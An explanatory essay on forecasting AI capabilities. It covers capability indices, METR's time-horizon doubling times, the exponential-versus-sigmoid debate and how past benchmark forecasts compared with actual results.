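A capability index avoids the floor and ceiling of any single test. Ho and colleagues built theirs from 38 benchmarks and 179 AI systems. They note that OpenAI's early systems GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. An index can use an easier test to distinguish those two and a harder one to distinguish later systems. Systems that have taken both tests link the two.

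Epoch AI's index is built this way and has no maximum, so a forecaster can extend its trend without hitting a ceiling at 100%, then convert the result into an expected score on a particular test. In the invented example above, extending the capability column from year 3 gives 50, and a forecaster who also knew how difficult the tasks were could have predicted the jump on the narrow test.

A benchmark's difficulty is hardest to estimate when the benchmark is new, which is also when the estimate would be most useful. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few systems have done well on them yet. Scores near zero show that a test is hard but not how hard. The predicted date when systems will start to do well on a new benchmark may therefore be too late, even if the forecast of capability is right.

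The scale is partly conventional. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index, according to its *FAQ*.

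GPT-5's capability score is about 46% higher than that of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original scale, and about 15% higher on Epoch AI's scale. Neither percentage is meaningful, because the scales' zero points are arbitrary. For the same reason, claims that a system's index score has doubled or is growing exponentially make no sense.

### Whether capability "really" grows in a straight line

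Capability rose by a steady amount each year on Ho and colleagues' scale, but the trend is linear only on that scale. It therefore doesn't show that AI progress is linear in general, or that people who forecast linearly have been right.

Suppose that C is a system's capability and D is a test's difficulty, as in Ho and colleagues' formula, and define a new capability X = e^C and a new difficulty d = e^D. The expected odds on a test are then

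score / (1 − score) = e^(α(C−D)) = (X/d)^α

Both versions predict the same score for every system on every test, so no benchmark result can be evidence for one over the other. But if C rises by 0.55 a year, X grows by a factor of about 1.73 a year, which makes progress linear in C and exponential in X.

Animals are a natural unit for measuring a herd, so 80 reindeer are twice as many as 40, whoever counts them. General capability has no such unit. A benchmark score counts solved tasks, so it depends on which tasks the test's developers included. A pupil who learns to add gains 10 points on a mathematics test with 10 addition questions and 90 calculus questions, but 90 points if those proportions are reversed.

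*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* applies this criticism to AI. People plot benchmark scores over time and look for speed-ups and turning points, although equal steps on the vertical axis need not be equal steps in ability. The post also questions combining benchmarks, which can amount to trying to extract more information than they contain. It suggests tracking particular milestones, comparing samples of what systems produce, and measuring how much people use AI or would pay for it. Such economic data arrive later and are harder to measure, but they are usually more meaningful.

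Epoch AI partly agrees, saying that the absolute values of its index are meaningless on their own and that other things people care about need not rise linearly with it. When the index was launched, for example, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. But Epoch AI maintains that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. That is hard to test without a separate measure of how impressive a system is.

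A forecast needs a measure that has behaved regularly and can be converted into something observable, but the measure doesn't need a natural unit. Ho and colleagues' scale converts into benchmark scores reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predictions explained about 81% of the variation in actual scores on average. A wrong capability forecast will show up as wrong predicted scores, whatever units the forecaster used.

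A sudden change in a trend's pace also remains when the units change. If the slope doubles overnight on one scale, it doubles on any smooth transformation of that scale, because the transformation stretches the line equally just before and just after the break. A gradual bend can disappear or reverse under the same transformation. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast. However, in simulated data without any acceleration, their method reported one 38% of the time on average.

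This reply justifies using the index to forecast, but it doesn't support the claim that capability itself grows linearly or exponentially. Critics who say that people extend AI progress in a straight line when it is really exponential have to name the measure they mean. Their criticism makes sense for a time horizon or computing power, because both have natural units and a true zero, but it mostly doesn't for a benchmark score near the middle of its range.

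### Whether people adjust to the subject

Forecasters should extend the same numbers differently depending on what the numbers describe, and psychologists have some evidence that people do. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum gave students one current value and asked them to predict the total, such as how much a film would earn altogether given its earnings so far, or how long a man would live given his current age.

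The best forecasting rule depends on the quantity. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts, so a good forecaster multiplies a film's takings so far by some factor. To forecast how long a member of the US House of Representatives will serve, it is better to add a roughly constant number of years to the time already served. Lifespans cluster around an average, so the forecast should hardly differ between a man of 18 and a man of 39. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the students' median answers with real data and found that the answers followed the right pattern in most cases. The students used the right kind of rule for the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs but overestimated their length.

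People can therefore switch between multiplying and adding when they know something about the subject. But the students saw a single value instead of a growing series, so the study doesn't show that they would recognise exponential growth. The medians may also overstate how much each student knew, since Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that a group could produce similar medians even if each member remembered only a couple of examples.

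Experiments that put different labels on the same data have had mixed results. In *Popular Consensus* (2011), the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a graph of global temperatures, labelled either as temperatures or as share prices. Participants continued the trend upwards under both labels. In Landier and colleagues' experiment, comparing the series to inflation also did not change people's errors.

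These results are consistent with Griffiths and Tenenbaum's. Neither temperatures nor share prices have an obvious ceiling, and knowing that a series resembles inflation gives little idea of how long a shock will last. A label seems more likely to matter when people can infer something about the quantity's limit from it, as they can from "lifespan" and might from "benchmark score". Meikle's comparison of humans with chimpanzees suggests that a label can also affect answers through wishful thinking.

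None of these experiments used an AI benchmark, and the invented poll with two labels couldn't show whether people understand the 100% ceiling. Pollsters could test this by keeping the benchmark label and showing some people scores of 10%, 20% and 40%, and others 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%. People who understand the ceiling should choose something close to 60% for the first series and 0.8% for the second. If most people add the last increment in both cases, they are probably following a habit that happens to work for the first series.

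## Which curve fits measured AI progress

Whether a forecast of AI progress is too low depends on the trend used for comparison, and much of the argument about that trend concerns METR's time-horizon chart. Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no fixed ceiling, so it could in principle keep doubling. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart obsessively for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

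### How METR gets a doubling time

METR fits two curves, one after the other. The first describes a single AI system. If h is the system's time horizon and t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, its chance of success is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success are simply h/t. A system with a time horizon of 60 minutes then has odds of 2 to 1 on a 30-minute task and 1 to 2 on a two-hour task. This S-curve has nothing to do with progress over time.

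METR plots the log of each record-setting system's time horizon, h, against its release date and fits a straight line, which means h grows exponentially. The doubling time is log 2 divided by the line's slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, also tested a linear trend in h and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than either and explained 98% of the variation in log h. But the horizons ran from a few seconds to about an hour, and over such a wide range a straight line can fit well even if the pace of growth changes.

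The pace of progress seems to have changed. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

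The two figures for 2019 match partly because METR reused its old results for the three earliest systems. For the other dates, the new tasks made growth look faster because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Some of the speed-up may come from the tasks used to measure it. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. Between those dates, the best systems moved through most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult. The trends from 2023 and 2024 both start inside that range. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

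METR has since corrected a mistake in its statistics. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction in March cut recent systems' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest pace in the table.

The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at 89 days per doubling. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

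Kinniment and colleagues extended the test in November 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview proved too capable for it. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that AI systems did worse on tasks that need judgement. AI systems designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

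### The case for a sigmoid

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 record-setting systems from METR's old results, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The turning point, after which a sigmoid's growth slows, was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid, but put the turning point far in the future.

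The sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Error measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the most recent systems. Giving GPT-3.5 a horizon of 5 minutes instead of 30 seconds, a tenfold error, adds as much to the squared error as missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 4.5 minutes, an error of less than 3%.

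Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. They also tested each curve on the same data they fitted it to, as METR did.

Their second model gives a reason to expect a plateau. It splits a system's time horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B is the ability of the base model, which comes from training on large amounts of data. R is the ability to reason step by step before answering, which AI companies began to train explicitly with o1 in 2024. B and R each follow a separate sigmoid, and the γs set how much each contributes. The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress in base models was already slowing, but rapid gains in reasoning kept the overall trend looking exponential.

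Ge and colleagues' model multiplies two quantities that each have a ceiling, so it would predict a plateau whatever data they fitted it to. The data can affect only the plateau's height and date. They state that the model assumes no further breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge whether one will come. Past progress in AI gives some reason to expect one, but no guarantee.

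### What later systems showed

A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. On METR's old tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4 had a time horizon of 109 minutes in July. The fitted curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes at its June turning point, which puts its ceiling at roughly 200 minutes.

METR had already published a higher figure on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, when it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart at 289 minutes on the old tasks. Ge and colleagues' list of systems stops just before Opus 4.5. The range for Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result alone couldn't rule out their curve.

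Later results contradicted the single sigmoid within a few months. METR measured time horizons of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview. Both figures come from the new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But raising the sigmoid's ceiling by 55% would bring it to only about 310 minutes, a third of Mythos Preview's horizon.

The two-part model is harder to test because its forecasts stay close to METR's seven-month doubling until about July 2026. Results from the spring were above both forecasts and can't be used to choose between them. If Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the new tasks had doubled every 196 days, the best systems would have reached a little under 9 hours by April 2026.

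The predicted plateau would have appeared only in the second half of the year, after METR's older tasks had become too easy for the best systems. The evidence since then comes from other measures, but it counts against a plateau. METR still found exponential growth on some tasks in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index that month. Neither result shows how long the growth will last.

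The paper's later version, for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still places the turning point in the past, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts, which is easier to defend than the title's claim.

### Why nobody can date the bend

Every exponential in the real world ends, but early data contain almost no information about when. Long before its turning point, a sigmoid with ceiling K, speed r and turning point m is approximately

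y ≈ K·e^(r(t−m)) = (K·e^(−rm))·e^(rt)

The data determine r and the quantity in brackets, but many pairs of K and m give the same quantity. Doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. With a doubling time of 196 days, the early curve is also the same if the ceiling is a thousand times as high and the turning point comes about five years later.

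METR rejects the sigmoid partly because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings, and partly because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a sigmoid is only 20% below the exponential two doublings before its turning point. METR's correction in March was that large, and the uncertainty ranges around its recent measurements are many times larger. A turning point could therefore be quite close without being visible in the data.

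The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* against people who expect AI progress to level off just in time. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that additions of solar power would stop growing, but the additions kept growing. Alexander puts Ge and colleagues' paper first in his list of such mistakes.

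He chose these examples because the forecasters predicted the bend too early, so the examples can't show how often forecasters make that mistake. He also describes the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. The early COVID-19 doublings in the United States lasted only weeks, and damped forecasts did better at longer range in the comparison that Harvey and Reimers cite. This evidence is a reason to expect some slowing, but it doesn't establish when the slowing will happen.

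### A rule for how long a trend lasts

Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a bend in a trend is to understand what drives the trend. For people who don't understand the causes, he recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, expects it to last another seven years, and sees a 22% chance that it will end within two.

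The figure follows from the assumption that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

s / (t + s)

For a trend that has lasted seven years (t = 7), the formula gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it ends within the next two years (s = 2). The chance that it ends within the next seven is one half, so the median remaining duration is seven years. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last enormously long.

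The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's own rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If AI progress sped up in 2024, as METR's doubling times suggest, the current trend is about two years old and, by that rule, has a 50% chance of ending within two more years. The fastest trend in METR's table is therefore also the one likely to end soonest under the rule.

The 22% is the chance of any change in the trend's shape, including a speedup. The chance of a slowdown is therefore lower, but the rule can't be used to calculate how much lower.

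The rule's assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. METR published its chart only after several years of growth, and investors took an interest because the growth was already spectacular. If people tend to notice trends late, the rule overestimates how long those trends have left. The rule also ignores what forecasters know, such as the cost of data centres. Alexander accepts this, and asks anyone who predicts a plateau to give an explicit model or use the rule. The same demand applies to anyone who predicts decades of further growth.

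### When the exponential forecast is the biased one

A forecaster who always expects growth to continue or speed up, and whose forecasts are usually too high, also has an extrapolation bias. The reaction to METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is an example of people extrapolating far from a short series. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The main figure, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

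Some commentators quickly derived dates from this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

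A forecast that the pace will keep rising treats a single increase, from 1 to 1.9, as a trend, which one year of data can't establish. These commentators reason that better AI could speed up the research that produces the next AI. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. However, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

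Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published points also fit more than one curve. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the data quite well. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, but forecasters who mistake part of a jump for lasting growth will overestimate future progress.

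Other commentators extend the time horizon beyond the range METR has measured. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, converted scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index into time horizons and estimated that the best systems could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with records of AI companies' own research. At an 80% success rate, he found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolation from the index gave figures 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

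A gap of that size is consistent with exponential growth. If the horizon on real work were always 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, it would double just as often but reach each level about five doublings later. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

OpenAI's own figures are less one-sided. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour research tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. METR's logistic formula converts these rates into approximate time horizons.

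| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These values are rough, especially at 80%, because they extend a curve from only two groups of tasks, and researchers may have given the agents different work in October. Still, the same records can be read as rapid exponential growth or as near-stagnation, depending on how reliable an AI system has to be. On METR's test tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

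METR's tasks leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses that a computer can score all of them, that none involve dealing with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits, and has found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since the success rates on OpenAI's messier tasks also roughly doubled in seven months. But he is right that exponential progress on METR's tasks doesn't imply the same elsewhere.

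General capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that the claim that AI is "hitting the wall" needs such a unit just as much as the claim that it is "improving exponentially".

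## How forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Benchmark forecasts are easy to check because anyone can look up the score when the date arrives. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict four such scores, and several larger forecasting exercises followed.

### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. MATH contains school-level competition problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other two benchmarks tested how well AI recognises actions in videos and classifies images altered to fool it. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compared the first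 year's forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

The forecasters expected progress on MATH to speed up, but their forecast was still far too low. The best known score in 2021 was 6.9%, and they predicted 12.7% for 2022, then 21%, 31% and 52% for the next three years. Their predicted yearly gains grew from about 6 points to 21, whereas repeating the first gain each year would have given only 30% by 2025. Steinhardt had found the 52% prediction surprisingly high, but AI nearly reached that score in 2022, three years early.

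The size of the miss also depends on timing, because Google published the 50.3% result, from a system called Minerva, on the day the question closed. Steinhardt puts the previous best score at about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, around $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. Four years before that date, Minerva's score was already around the 75th percentile of the forecast. Small prizes, which averaged about $20 per question, may therefore not fully explain the errors in the other forecasts.

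In 2021, MATH had only one known score, so there was no trend to extend. The MMLU leaderboard had two, 43.9% from July 2020 and 48.9% from October 2020, leaving aside systems with extra training for such questions. A straight line through those points reaches 90% by June 2022, but no system beat 48.9% for almost a year after October 2020. Spreading the 5-point gain over the whole period from July 2020 to the end of the contest gives a slower line, which reaches only 52% by June 2022. The forecast of 57.1% was somewhat above that, and the outcome was well above the forecast. The MMLU forecast is the closest the contest came to an example of linear extrapolation, and only if the slower line is used.

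### Comparing the 2023 forecasts with three continuations

An underestimate is evidence of linear extrapolation only if the forecast is close to the linear continuation and the outcome is well above it. The next round is a better test because forecasters had more scores to work with. In July 2022, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group preparing forecasts for June 2023, which he published in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022). He also recorded the median forecasts at the time on Hypermind and on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions.

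The continuations below extend the average pace between two scores on each benchmark by adding percentage points, multiplying the score or multiplying the odds. The two scores are 6.9% (March 2021) and 50.3% (June 2022) for MATH, and 43.9% (July 2020) and 67.5% (March 2022) for MMLU.

| Best score by 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Linear continuation | 83% | 85% |
| Exponential continuation | 226% | 93% |
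| Odds-based continuation | 88% | 81% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

On MATH, every median forecast and the actual score were well below the linear continuation. Steinhardt's own linear calculation, which used a slightly higher monthly rate, gave 85.1%. He rejected it because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large first gain. He instead assumed that MATH scores would improve about 60% as fast as before, which gave 71%, very close to the result.

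On MMLU, Steinhardt's median was nearest to the odds-based continuation, which rises to 84% after a correction for lucky guesses. Hypermind's median was 12 to 13 points below the linear continuation, so its forecasters' underestimate of progress did not come from extending the linear trend. The linear continuation still reaches 79% if the 2020–2022 gain is spread over the period up to July 2022, which makes the trend slower.

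Hypermind's MMLU forecast looked too low at the time. Minerva was better at science and mathematics questions than DeepMind's Chinchilla, which held the MMLU record. Steinhardt calculated that combining each system's best subjects would already give 74.2%, more than Hypermind expected for the following summer. The forecasters seem to have missed a public result, or perhaps some had not updated their forecasts.

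Forecasters also couldn't know what AI companies had not yet published. GPT-4, which set the MMLU record of 86.4%, came out in March 2023. A Hypermind contestant commented on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public.

Steinhardt gave ranges as well as medians. His 10th to 90th percentile range for MATH was 55% to 90%, and his 25th to 75th percentile range for MMLU was 77% to 89%. Both results fell within these ranges. He judged that Metaculus's forecasts were slightly better than his own, and that both were clearly better than Hypermind's.

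Metaculus forecasters were too optimistic about MATH. Their median forecast was 74% in July 2022, and the forecast recorded on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* has a median of 76.3%, with a middle half from 70.7% to 79.5%. The outcome was 69.6%, just below that range. Some forecasters had probably raised their expectations slightly too far after Minerva surprised them.

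### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants worked in teams for four months, earned prizes for persuasive explanations and made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October (Hadshar and Forecasting Research Institute, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Few of the experts specialised in AI, and only nine AI specialists answered the main question about when advanced AI would arrive.

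Three questions were about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

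| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on all four questions, superforecasters by more. Experts had given the QuALITY result close to an even chance, so they were hardly surprised by it.

The MATH forecasts again don't look like linear extrapolations. Steinhardt reports that the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, while a linear extrapolation of the scores known in the summer of 2022 passes 100% around the start of 2024. The experts must have expected progress to slow considerably, whether because scores can't exceed 100% or for some other reason.

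When they began, many superforecasters apparently didn't know about Minerva or hadn't predicted it. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although AI had already reached 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts, and one explanation from the tournament cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have started higher simply because they heard about Minerva in time.

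Superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions resolved by then. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. The questions also covered energy, weapons and other subjects, so this gap doesn't show how much the public underestimated AI.

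The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. A general habit of expecting too little from new technology can't explain both these errors and the low forecasts of benchmark scores.

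A simple rule that continued the current trend was at least as accurate as the typical participant over the 38 questions. This was partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, so the result is only weak evidence about fast-moving benchmarks. But it does show that replacing trend extrapolation with judgement doesn't always help.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The largest set of resolved forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model, while the survey was open.

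Respondents were mostly followers of AI Digest and unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Nearly three quarters said they had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | After o3 | Median for end of 2025 | Outcome |
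|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Stronger systems might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

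FrontierMath shows that a sudden jump can be a poor guide to later progress. The best score rose from 2% to about 24% within about a month of the benchmark's release. Continuing at 22 points a month would have taken it past 100% by the spring, but it ended the year at 40.7%. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards, so respondents reacted slightly too strongly to the jump. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote up the results had overestimated by more, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50%. Part of the jump also wasn't real, because OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, and o3 scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's own tests.

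Most respondents who explained their low forecasts for Cybench said that the tasks were hard, or that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might draw attention to the dangers, rather than continuing the existing trend. For SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned from an S-curve. They argued that scores rise quickly in the steep middle part and expected them to get close to the maximum within a year, but their forecasts were too high.

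Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held down SWE-bench Verified scores, since earlier checks suggested an error rate of 5% to 10%. That seems less certain after an audit OpenAI reported in February 2026. It covered 138 problems that AI systems often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which would limit a system that hadn't seen the answers in training to a score of roughly 84%. Forecasters who predicted 88% may have understood AI progress well but overestimated the highest score the benchmark allowed.

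Survey respondents made their largest underestimate on revenue, which, unlike a benchmark score, isn't capped at 100%. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents explained that revenue had been growing two- or threefold a year, so they were extrapolating exponentially, but with too small a factor. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue was already around $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Timmers and Wagenaar proposed a similar explanation for their laboratory results, that people recognise constant-factor growth but underestimate the factor, though in this case growth may simply have sped up.

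Forecasts of AI's wider effects varied in accuracy. OpenAI rated the dangers of its own systems, and respondents correctly thought the ratings for cybersecurity and for acting independently would probably rise from low to medium. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers would rise to high, and it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

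People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Newer and longer-running questions

Experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, also forecast benchmark scores. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys, so haste doesn't obviously explain errors. One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. The median expert reportedly predicted a best score of 14% for 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reportedly scored 33% on one set of the problems. Sets can differ in difficulty, so this score alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, but the other sets would have to be much harder for 14% to be right.

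The Forecasting Research Institute has also published its own linear extrapolation of how well AI systems predict the future. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best AI system in its sample and 0.081 for superforecasters. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend, the institute expected AI to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

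By the autumn of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute cautions that the uncertainty ranges overlap and that the ranking may change as more questions resolve. If the result holds, the linear extrapolation predicted parity at about the right time or slightly too late. Linear extrapolation can work well over a year or so because the rate of progress has little time to change.

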